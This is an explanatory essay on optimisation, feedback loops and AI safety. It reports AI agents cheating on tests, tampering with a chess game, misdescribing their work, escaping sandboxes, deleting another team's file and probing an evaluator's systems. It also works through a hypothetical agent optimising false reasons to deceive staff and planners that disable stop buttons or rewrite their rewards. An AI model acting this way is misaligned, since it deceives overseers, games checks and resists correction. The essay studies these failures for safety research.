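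The scheme would help with a hidden agent only if the specification covered the right behaviour. A control program proven to keep servers cool in a world of pipes might still send messages in a world with people. Proving that the program can only send valve commands, whatever readings it receives, would rule out messages through that channel. This is much easier to prove because it concerns the program and not the world.

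The scheme works best where the object has an exact description, as Google DeepMind's chip circuit did. As of 2026, applying it to a hospital or a city is still an aspiration, because that would need a world model that reliably covers how people behave and a specification of everything that matters to them.

A less demanding alternative is a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a 2025 paper by Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving that presents safety cases as a scalable approach for the most advanced AI. A safety case for the data centre could include a proof about valve commands, a year's trial of the pumps and an engineer's judgement about how the night staff would react to an alarm.

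## Does feedback from repeated use make the planner optimise the world?

A planner that takes no account of the world during any run can still be part of a larger process that does. The company that owns the data centre will compare its electricity bill with the predicted one, refit the simulation to new readings, and replace planners whose results are disappointing. Each of these steps lets events in W affect which plans the planner returns next month.

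Suppose M is a learned model, and the company retrains it on records from 100 buildings. In each building a planner runs every five minutes, and one plan in a million sets off the banging pipes that make staff switch the servers off. The records will then contain about ten bangs a year, each followed by a sharp fall in electricity use. M still has no variable for noise or staff, but retraining may teach it that a certain rhythm of valve movements goes with a very low bill. M would then contain the outside shortcut as a correlation, and the search would favour plans that set off the banging. Ten examples in ten million may be too few for M to learn this, but if it does, the planners will soon add many more to the records.

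This can happen even if M is hand-written and never changes. Suppose the company runs a slightly different version of the planner in each building, and every month it replaces the 20 versions that have the highest bills with copies of the 20 that have the lowest. If one version happens to produce plans that bang, its building has the lowest bill. There will be two such versions after one month, 16 after four months and 100 after nine. Every run still scores plans by M(a) alone, but the company scores the versions by W. The company is repeating lucky accidents, which is Byrnes's Level 1 optimisation.

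### Projects that outlast others

Selection of this kind can happen without a formal rule. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* pointed out that a system may survive because of the good consequences of its behaviour without noticing them. Some prediction projects will happen to have a bias that makes people less likely to shut them down, and over time a growing share of the surviving projects will have that bias. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 projects flatter their funders, and that each year the funders close half of the ordinary projects but only a quarter of the flattering ones. After five years, about 28 ordinary projects and 24 flattering ones remain, so the flattering share has grown from 10% to 46%. New projects that imitate the survivors would spread the bias further. The commenter thought that making survival depend on accuracy might help, but added that whatever made a project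 accurate in the past might make it inaccurate later.

Byrnes replied by separating the engineer, the algorithm that chooses a model, and the model itself. Byrnes argued that the engineer is human and the algorithm is well understood, so only the model is a worry, and it can't act on any bad tendencies if it has no information about how it could affect the world. Byrnes added that camera designers also carry over the features they like into later versions, and nobody finds this form of optimisation alarming. The commenter objected that cameras don't learn, and that evolution produced people even though it is also well understood.

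Keeping information from the model prevents it from planning, but the funders favour flattery whether or not the model plans anything, so this part of the reply does not answer the objection. The camera comparison is more useful because it addresses how strong the selection is. A company that releases one camera a year goes through few rounds of selection, and a camera has little influence on the engineers who judge it. Owners who replace planners every month go through many more, and the plans may affect the people who judge them.

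Being in use can help keep a system in use. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe tests of Roblox's recommender, the software that chooses what each user of the games platform sees. A new version usually goes to a small group of users, while the current version shapes everyone else's behaviour and most of the training data. A new thumbnail format made no significant difference in tests before launch, but results improved afterwards, perhaps because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. The current version can therefore outperform a better new version in a test just because people have adapted to it. Training each version only on its own users' data would make the comparison fairer, but Zheng and Zhao warn that this can be prohibitively expensive.

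### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using the model. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on D(θ). A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ), so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that result from its own use.

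Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. The same sums work for a video site that predicts how many viewers will watch a video, and displays the video more prominently if the prediction is high. If the site predicts a share *q*, the share who watch is

p = 0.7 + 0.25 (q − 0.5)

If a viewer who watches counts as 1 and one who doesn't counts as 0, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

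| Prediction | Share who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 75% | 76.25% | 0.181 |
| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% (optimal) | 80% | 0.170 |

A site that first predicts that 70% of people will watch, and keeps retraining on what they do, moves to 75%, then to 76.25%, and settles at 76.7%, where its prediction matches the share who watch. The prediction with the lowest average error is 90%, even though only 80% of people then watch. The higher prediction persuades more people to watch, and behaviour that happens 80% of the time is easier to predict than behaviour that happens 77% of the time.

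Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, call fitting the current data *learning* and moving the data to where errors are smaller *steering*. They compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data there never contradict the model. Ordinary retraining only learns, because it treats the latest data as if they would have been the same whatever the site had predicted, and so it stops at 76.7%. If the site instead tries five versions on separate groups of viewers, predicting 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and keeps the one with the lowest measured error, it will keep the version that predicts 90%. Comparing versions by their results in use finds the prediction that steers best, without anyone having to model the viewers.

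A predictor can settle on a stable answer without retraining or any knowledge of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which operators keep asking a machine the same question. Each time, the machine treats its last published prediction as one more fact about the world, until its answer stops changing.

Stable points can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. Optimal points can be worse for the people involved. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. Retraining never settles, because a high prediction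 leads to extra care and few deaths, which then lead to a low prediction and no extra care. The prediction with the lowest error is exactly 70%, which is too low to trigger the extra care, so 90% of these patients die. Its average squared error is 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a prediction slightly above 70%.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

Hudson lists economic competition and *population-based training* among the ways a predictor could come to give such an answer. Population-based training applies the data-centre company's replacement rule to neural networks. It trains many at once and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how this affects systems that can raise their scores by changing their surroundings. *Auto-induced distributional shift*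 is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a change is *hidden* if the system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained each learner only on the reward for the current round, so it should have learned to defect.

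Without population-based training, the learners almost always defected. Adding it often led them to learn to cooperate, particularly in large populations with short intervals between replacements, even though the reward was the same. A learner that has been cooperating starts the next round in a better position, so it can have a higher score when the training process chooses which learners to copy. In another test, a learner could make one prediction slightly worse to remove the randomness from a number it would have to predict later. Population-based training often produced learners that did this.

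An outer training loop that adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over several rounds also revealed the incentive, as copying successful learners had. Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward for each move, sometimes revealed it even with no outer loop. Because a Q-learner tends to repeat its moves, it mostly sees the reward for cooperating after it has just cooperated, which makes cooperation look better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, but this result required specially chosen starting conditions. Without them, it always learned to defect.

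Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although populations of ten with replacement after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping removes only delayed benefits, so moving planners between data centres every day would not stop the pipes from banging, because the electricity use falls before the planner moves on.

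Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever type of article they saw at the top of the page, and those who liked it used the site more. A network learned to predict their clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically ended up as a single type. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, so the experiment measures only how much the training method added. Population-based training increased drift only among networks that were more than about 60% accurate. Among less accurate networks, it led to less drift than ordinary training did. Context swapping didn't help here, probably because the users in different copies of the site came to differ, so a network suited to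 one copy did badly in the next.

### Recommenders in use

In a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, feedback of this kind worked against the owners' stated aim. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a week-long campaign in 2022 for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users until each had received one. This increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

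Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to find out that they liked it. The reminders revealed this, and the recommender then showed those users more. It learned from what people watched, and the reminders gave it better information about how to keep them watching. Nobody programmed it to resist the campaign. Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct.

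Retraining can also affect people who never use the recommender, such as restaurant owners. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Moro, 2026) simulated recommendations for places to eat, using records of how people move around four American metropolitan areas. Under every algorithm, at least a fifth of venues stopped getting visits, and retraining caused more than half of this loss. The more accurate algorithms also left people more segregated by income.

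People can train a system without meaning to, by choosing which of its outputs to keep. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, gave a small language model three kinds of planning puzzle, kept the solutions that a checking program accepted, and trained the next version on them. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had roughly tripled for two kinds and risen fivefold for the third. They also proved that this procedure is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for every output kept and 0 for the rest. The experiment rewarded correct plans, but a company that trains its next model on the outputs users chose to post online rewards whatever made them post those outputs.

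### Ways to break the loop

The simplest way to keep the banging pipes out of M is to freeze it, but then M won't reflect later changes in the building. Pumps lose efficiency, for example, so a schedule with little margin for error may overheat a server after a few years. Freezing M also doesn't stop the company from choosing between versions of the planner by their electricity bills.

To prevent that as well, the company would have to choose versions only by their scores in simulation. A version whose plans cause banging would then have no advantage. But a version that exploits the bug that makes small pumps look free would get the best score, and the bill that would expose it would no longer affect the choice. As a compromise, the company could use the bill only as an alarm. It would stop the planner if the bill differed greatly from the prediction, and wait until somebody had explained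 the difference, but it would never make more copies of a version because its bill was low. The company would then give up real improvements that don't show up in the simulation.

Engineers can also correct M themselves by building a design, finding where it differs from the simulation and fixing the simulation. If they measure a worn pump and update its efficiency, they add a fact about the pump without adding the link between valve rhythms and low bills. This takes much more work than automatic retraining, and they have to investigate results that are better than predicted as carefully as those that are worse. A bang makes the bill lower than predicted, so engineers who investigate only high bills will miss it, and engineers who adjust M until it matches every bill will build the bang's effect into M.

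Records from a working system can mislead these engineers. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk of pneumonia because they had already received more aggressive care. In the same way, if technicians quietly open extra valves whenever a schedule looks dangerous, the records will make dangerous schedules look safe. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) warns that naive retraining carries this kind of bias from one model to the next. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

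Experiments can help separate a system's effects from everything else. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) detects whether predictions influence outcomes by varying the predictions and comparing what follows, but some settings allow too few trials to tell. The data-centre company could run randomly chosen schedules on some days, but this would waste energy. It would need about three million random plans to have a 95% chance of hearing even one bang.

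Hudson's remedy changes the score instead. Two predictors each predict what would happen under every available action, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Making the outcome easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains by it. In the intensive-care unit, both would score best by reporting the true chances of death with and without extra care, and the doctors could then choose the care. Hudson's main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. The hospital would also have to pay for a second predictor. The method wouldn't work for electricity bills, because a planner that frightens the staff lowers the bill only in its own building, not its rival's.

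## What do AI systems with broad knowledge do when given the same narrow goals?

If a chess engine never tampers with the game because its simulation contains only chess, then a system with the same goal and much broader knowledge should tamper at least sometimes. Researchers can test this with large language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Companies now run many of these models as *agents*, which type commands and use other software to complete a task.

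### Chess against Stockfish

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, told several language models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Morris (2025) explains in *Sore loser* that the models always played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a program that runs whatever commands its user types. The shell also let them do more than move pieces, and some models used it to get their moves from Stockfish or to rewrite parts of the game.

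Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) reports hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials, or about one in six of its attempts. No other model tried without a hint from the researchers. According to Morris, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated when the researchers prompted them. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, Chess.com's account of the study, adds that some models couldn't work out how to cheat.

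In one game, a model reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then played what Yudkowsky calls real-world chess by changing the stored position in its own favour, and Stockfish resigned.

Stockfish had the same goal but was playing logical chess. According to *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which measures human players against Stockfish 8, the engine takes a configuration of pieces, works backwards from the ends of possible lines of play on the assumption that each side always makes its best reply, and returns the best move. The configuration contains no files or shell, so Stockfish never compares tampering with an ordinary move. This holds whether or not chess programs have goals.

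A planner that can't represent tampering won't tamper, but it also won't notice when something else does. Stockfish therefore had no defence when the model altered the stored position. It started its next search from the altered position and correctly found that it was losing.

### Other differences between the players

The language models differed from Stockfish in both what they knew and what they could do, so the study can't show how much of the tampering was due to knowledge. The models could type any command in a shell, while Stockfish could only return a move. A language model that had to pick from a list of legal moves couldn't have rewritten the game, however much it knew about computers, but giving Stockfish a shell wouldn't have changed its search.

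The models were also much worse at chess. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), researchers had newer language models choose moves from a list of candidates in 20 games each against a weakened Stockfish. Five of the seven models typically ended up in positions about as bad as a random player's, even with Stockfish's rating reduced to 1,320, roughly that of a casual club player. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro held its own against Stockfish at a rating of 2,200. At full strength, Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 3,300, well above any human player's.

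The models in Palisade's study had almost no chance of winning honestly. They were like the solver asked to cut electricity use by 10% when the best cooling schedule saves only 7%. The 37% is therefore the rate at which o1-preview tried to cheat when honest play was nearly hopeless, and it may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on tasks it could do properly.

The goals also differed in form. Stockfish's objective is code that scores positions, while the models had to interpret an instruction in English. Most people would take "win" to mean "win by the rules", but the instruction didn't include that condition, so some of the cheating may have come from misreading the task. If so, clearer instructions should remove most of it, and other researchers have since tested this.

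### Cheating rates in 2026

Newer tests cover ordinary computer work, where an agent can often succeed honestly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes a measure of how often agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

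The table gives eight of the 20 results, including some that InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported from the same test.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
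| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. All of these models were trained on a great deal of text about files, tests and scoring programs, and GPT-6.2 Astra presumably has at least as much knowledge of them as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Broad knowledge makes the shortcuts possible, but something else must explain why one agent takes them so much more often than another.

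Training is the most likely explanation for why some models cheat more than others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI analysed tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others. AISI concludes that a developer's training techniques substantially affect the rate. The chess study is weak evidence for the same conclusion, since the released version of o1 didn't cheat unprompted, although it probably knew as much about computers as the preview did.

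This is partly an argument by elimination, because neither AISI nor Gray Swan trained the same model in two ways and compared the results. Weaker models may also cheat more because they can't do the task, or less because they can't find the shortcut. But it is clear how training could encourage cheating. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for getting the desired results, and if an automatic check decides whether a model has succeeded, a cheat that passes the check earns the reward. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

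Instructions help too, though not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some cheating continued despite these explicit rules, so misreading the task can't account for all of it. However, four models cheated more under this prompt, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to other shortcuts, much as Veedrac's imaginary model found ways round its user's rules.

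Agents can also copy shortcuts from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When Vaid told agents that the project would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see others' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

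Seeing the teammate's work seems to have made the agents more willing to look for cheats, and did more than show them a shortcut they hadn't thought of. Vaid also gave agents a new problem with no earlier work to copy. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A chess engine can't be influenced in this way during a game, because it has no way to take in a description of somebody else's cheating.

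Measured rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Gray Swan found the same rate for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 10% and 30% respectively on a different benchmark that is still in development. In some of these runs Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own solutions, and peralice at first thought the graders had marked honest work as cheating. AISI likewise found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and said it was wrong less than half the time.

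Even the lowest rate in the table would be high for a system that runs constantly. An agent that made a decision every five minutes and cheated in 0.8% of them would cheat about 840 times a year, though most routine decisions presumably offer less to gain by cheating than a test scenario does. The data-centre planner had about a 10% chance of banging the pipes at least once in a year. Its figure comes from how it computes scores, provided the four premises hold, whereas the agent's is an estimate from tests that may not resemble its next task.

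### Why a contained model is not a sandboxed planner

Developers often run general models in a *sandbox*, which in computer security means an isolated environment that a program isn't supposed to be able to leave. This isolation works differently from a sandboxed planner's. It restricts what the model's commands can reach, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned about the outside world, computers, or AI systems and the people who test them.

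Containment therefore makes a model narrow in only the first of the four senses, by limiting its possible outputs. The model still knows about most of the world, and its goal may concern things outside the sandbox. It may also know a good deal about its own situation (self-location). When peralice added one line to a task, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the line could affect only a system that knows what a benchmark is and can connect that fact with its own situation.

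A general model can also take into account that it is acting in a simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from the testing company Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5, while running a simulated business, called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it anyway. It also considered withholding a payment from customers because they were part of the simulation. The data-centre planner could not reason this way, because it evaluates only M and has no concept of a more real world in which consequences might count for more or less.

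This difference matters most when the containment fails. If someone accidentally leaves a chess engine's computer connected to the internet, the engine goes on comparing chess positions, but a general agent with a hard task in the same position might find the connection useful.

Several incidents in 2026 show that this is a practical problem. In July, OpenAI said that some of its models had escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). According to InternetUA, the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Their goal was as narrow as winning a chess game, but a system with broad knowledge could infer that the answers might exist elsewhere. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing. Somebody had given them internet access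 by mistake, so they did not break out of a sandbox.

In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an unsolvable test, so, as in the chess study, the model had no honest way to reach the goal. It kept trying to cheat, and eventually tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from the open internet. This triggered a security alert but did no damage. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

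TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model had gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In October the company said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes further changes, including a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

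These measures are sensible, and cutting the connection removes many shortcuts at once, but they have to work every time against a system that may be looking for a gap. Isolating the computer also helps with a sandboxed planner, mainly by guarding against inward leaks, but the planner doesn't need every barrier to hold in order to ignore outside shortcuts.

### When a general agent calls a narrow solver

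Many useful systems will combine a general agent with a narrow solver. The agent reads a request, turns part of it into a precise problem, gives that problem to the solver, and acts on the answer. This is attractive because language models are good at interpreting requests and solvers are good at finding exact optima. It might also seem safer than letting the agent do all the work itself.

In the chess study, for example, some of the models got their moves from Stockfish, which did what a narrow planner should do. It received a position and returned a strong, legal move, as it would have for a student analysing the game at home. The models cheated by getting help during the match, but Stockfish had no information about the match.

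A general agent can also use a solver to improve a scheme directly. Suppose the data-centre company tells an agent to cut electricity use by 10%. The agent runs the cooling planner and gets a schedule that saves 7%. Unlike the planner, the agent knows that the three shift managers can switch servers off. It thinks of three false reasons for asking them to do so, and decides to use each reason only once in case the managers talk to each other. It then estimates the chance that each manager will believe each reason.

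| | Reason 1 | Reason 2 | Reason 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Manager B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Manager C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The agent sends the nine numbers, without labels, to a solver that matches rows to columns to make the total as large as possible. The best of the six possible matchings gives reason 3 to manager A, reason 2 to manager B and reason 1 to manager C. Its total is 1.6, so the agent can expect to fool an average of 1.6 of the three managers.

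The solver is narrow in all four ways. It has six possible outputs, each just a set of row and column pairs, and a person could check all six in a minute. Its model of the world is a table of nine numbers, its objective is a sum of three of them, and it has no representation of itself. It would have given the same answer if the numbers had described the savings from running three pumps on three water circuits. Yet the system as a whole has produced an optimised plan for deceiving the staff, because the agent encoded the outside shortcut in the numbers and decoded it when it read the answer.

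AlphaEvolve shows that it doesn't matter much whether the general model calls the search or is called by it. In AlphaEvolve, a simple search loop calls a general model, and the winning strategy still used the model's knowledge of how to trick a simulated guard.

Engineers can limit the agent's influence by writing M and U themselves and connecting the planner's output directly to the valve controller. The agent then can't pose a new problem or reinterpret the answer. But if it still supplies the starting temperatures, it could report that the servers are cooler than they are. The planner would choose less cooling and the electricity bill would fall, just as Stockfish resigned after searching from a position somebody else had altered. To prevent this, the readings would also have to come straight from the sensors. The agent would then have little to do except explain the schedule to the staff.

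## Can a planner know about the world and have no incentive to exploit it?

A general agent may know a lot that would improve the cooling, such as which customers will need more power tomorrow and how the night shift treats the pumps. Excluding it from the planning wastes that knowledge. Several researchers have designed systems that use broad knowledge but gain nothing by misusing it. Most of these designs stop something in the world from affecting the system's score.

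### Tracing an incentive with arrows

A *causal influence diagram* shows these links. Each variable is a node, with arrows to the variables it directly affects. At least one node is a decision and at least one is a utility, the quantity that the system maximises. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses these diagrams to find *instrumental control incentives*, a concept from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Roughly, a system has this incentive over a variable X if it could get higher utility by controlling X directly.

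Under Everitt and colleagues' exact test, a system has a control incentive over a variable X if its expected utility would change were X to behave as if the system had made a different decision. The test assumes that the system actually makes its best decision and that the decision's other effects stay the same. A system can have this incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to X and on to its utility.

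The diagram for the data-centre planner has two chains:

PLAN → simulated heat and energy → SCORE

PLAN → real valves → noise → staff → electricity bill

The planner has a control incentive over the simulated heat and energy, but none over the staff, because the second chain never reaches the score. (The pipes may still bang by accident, since the diagram shows only incentives.) If engineers add the staff to M, they create a third chain:

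PLAN → simulated noise → simulated staff → simulated energy → SCORE

The planner now has a control incentive over the simulated staff, and a plan that frightens them would probably frighten the real staff too. A design that keeps the staff in the model therefore has to break a link in this chain or change what the system maximises.

### Planning without the stop button

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) cuts arrows inside the agent's model. The agent learns as accurate a model of the world as it can, then changes that model in a way its designers chose. It finds the best action in the changed model and performs that action in the real world.

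Holtman defines such agents with two diagrams. One shows the *learning world*, which may be the real one. At each step, the agent observes the state *s*, takes an action, and adds what happened to a record *o*. A learning function 𝓛 turns the record into a predictor, L = 𝓛(o), which gives the probability of each possible next state after a given state and action. The other diagram shows the *planning world*, a projection that starts from *s* and uses L to work out what would follow. The agent finds the policy

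π* = argmax E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards in the planning world, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. The agent then performs π*(s) in the learning world. A *factual* planner has a planning world as accurate as L allows, while a *counterfactual* planner has one that its designers deliberately made inaccurate.

By this definition, a sandboxed planner is an extreme counterfactual planner, because its planning world leaves out nearly everything in the real world. Holtman's agents can plan in a world that leaves out only the effects that would give them a bad incentive.

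One of these agents has an emergency stop button. In the learning world, the agent performs π*(s) while a switch is set to "go" and does nothing once it is set to "stop". The switch moves to "stop" permanently if somebody presses the button, a time limit passes, or the agent's expected utility in the planning world exceeds a set maximum. The last condition is meant to catch a sudden growth in the agent's power. The planning world has no switch. It may contain the button and people who press it, but pressing it there doesn't stop the agent's later actions.

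Suppose an agent of this kind runs the cooling for 30 days and saves 100 units of energy on each day it works. It predicts that the staff will press the button at the end of day 10. It could prevent this by spending day 1 disabling the button, but it would save no energy that day.

| Plan | Predicted saving, factual planner | Predicted saving, counterfactual planner |
|---|---|---|
| Work every day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
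| Disable the button on day 1, then work | 2,900 | 2,900 |

The factual planner disables the button. The counterfactual planner works until the staff press the button and then stops, so it saves 1,000 units instead of the 3,000 it predicted.

Holtman calls an agent *indifferent* to a variable in its planning world if the variable's behaviour doesn't affect the agent's expected utility. The same method can make an agent indifferent to changes in its goal. Holtman imagines a paperclip-making agent with a terminal through which people can correct its reward function. The agent can either make ten paperclips or type in a new function that gives it a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next step. A factual planner types in the new function, and would fight the staff for the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning. A counterfactual planner calculates all future rewards in its planning world with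 the current function, so it would gain nothing by tampering and would lose the ten paperclips it could have made.

Holtman argues that people treat two agents as one when they expect a clever enough agent to notice that the stop button limits its reward and remove it. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and the button doesn't limit its reward there. The agent in the real world just performs whatever action the calculation returns. This seems right for a search that programmers have written in this form, but it doesn't cover a neural network that learns from its real results. Real button presses would make those results worse, so training could favour preventing them.

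### Would the agent keep the button working?

An agent with no reason to disable the button also has no reason to look after it. Suppose it could use the button's cable to connect another temperature sensor, which would save one more unit over the month. That plan scores 3,001 and leaving the cable alone scores 3,000, so the agent takes the cable. In a similar example from Holtman, the paperclip agent breaks up its input terminal for scrap metal. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it can still earn reward by making paperclips from the metal. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and providing cheaper metal nearby.

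The designers could reward the agent for keeping the button working, but this would create a new control incentive. The agent might then lock the control room to protect the button from careless staff.

Holtman also describes indirect reasons to disable the button. An agent that considers threatening people might predict that its threats would work better if it first blocked their access to the button. The limit on expected utility might stop the agent before it acted, but only if the scheme's expected utility exceeded the limit.

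Sub-agents cause another problem. If the agent builds a second machine to help with its task, it has no reason to give that machine a stop button, since doing so would add nothing to its reward. Pressing the original button would then stop the agent but leave the second machine running. Holtman regards the general problem of stopping sub-agents as unsolved.

Making the planning world inaccurate can have odd side effects too. In the input-terminal agent's planning world, people have a terminal that doesn't work. In Holtman's earlier simulations, they attacked the agent because they had no other way to correct it, and this affected the agent's behaviour in the learning world. Holtman suggests that designers could discourage an agent from starting a fight by giving the people in its planning world powerful weapons or allies, but warns that this might make the input-terminal agent more dangerous.

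### A sealed room

Holtman's simplest counterfactual planner looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a similar limit with a physical barrier. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the total reward for the current episode. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

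The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then the agent has received all the rewards it is trying to maximise, so power in the outside world would come too late to help. The diagram of the true situation therefore has no chain from the agent's text through the outside world to the current rewards.

But the agent plans with the model it has learned, which may not match that diagram. It might give some weight to the hypothesis that the reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell, and that it could trick the operator into having somebody change the cell after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the agent's experience as well as the true one. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a causal diagram that looks safe does not guarantee safe behaviour.

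Their solution is to penalise memory use. Each of the agent's candidate models is a program that predicts observations and rewards. The program has ℓ memory cells for calculations during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. The agent multiplies the program's starting weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to work out those events before it can predict the rewards, which takes extra memory during the episode. A model in which they don't can wait until the episode is over. If β is ½ and the outside events take 1,000 extra cells, the penalty reduces the first model's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. (Cohen and Hutter's argument about Model N and Model M relies on a similar difference in length.)

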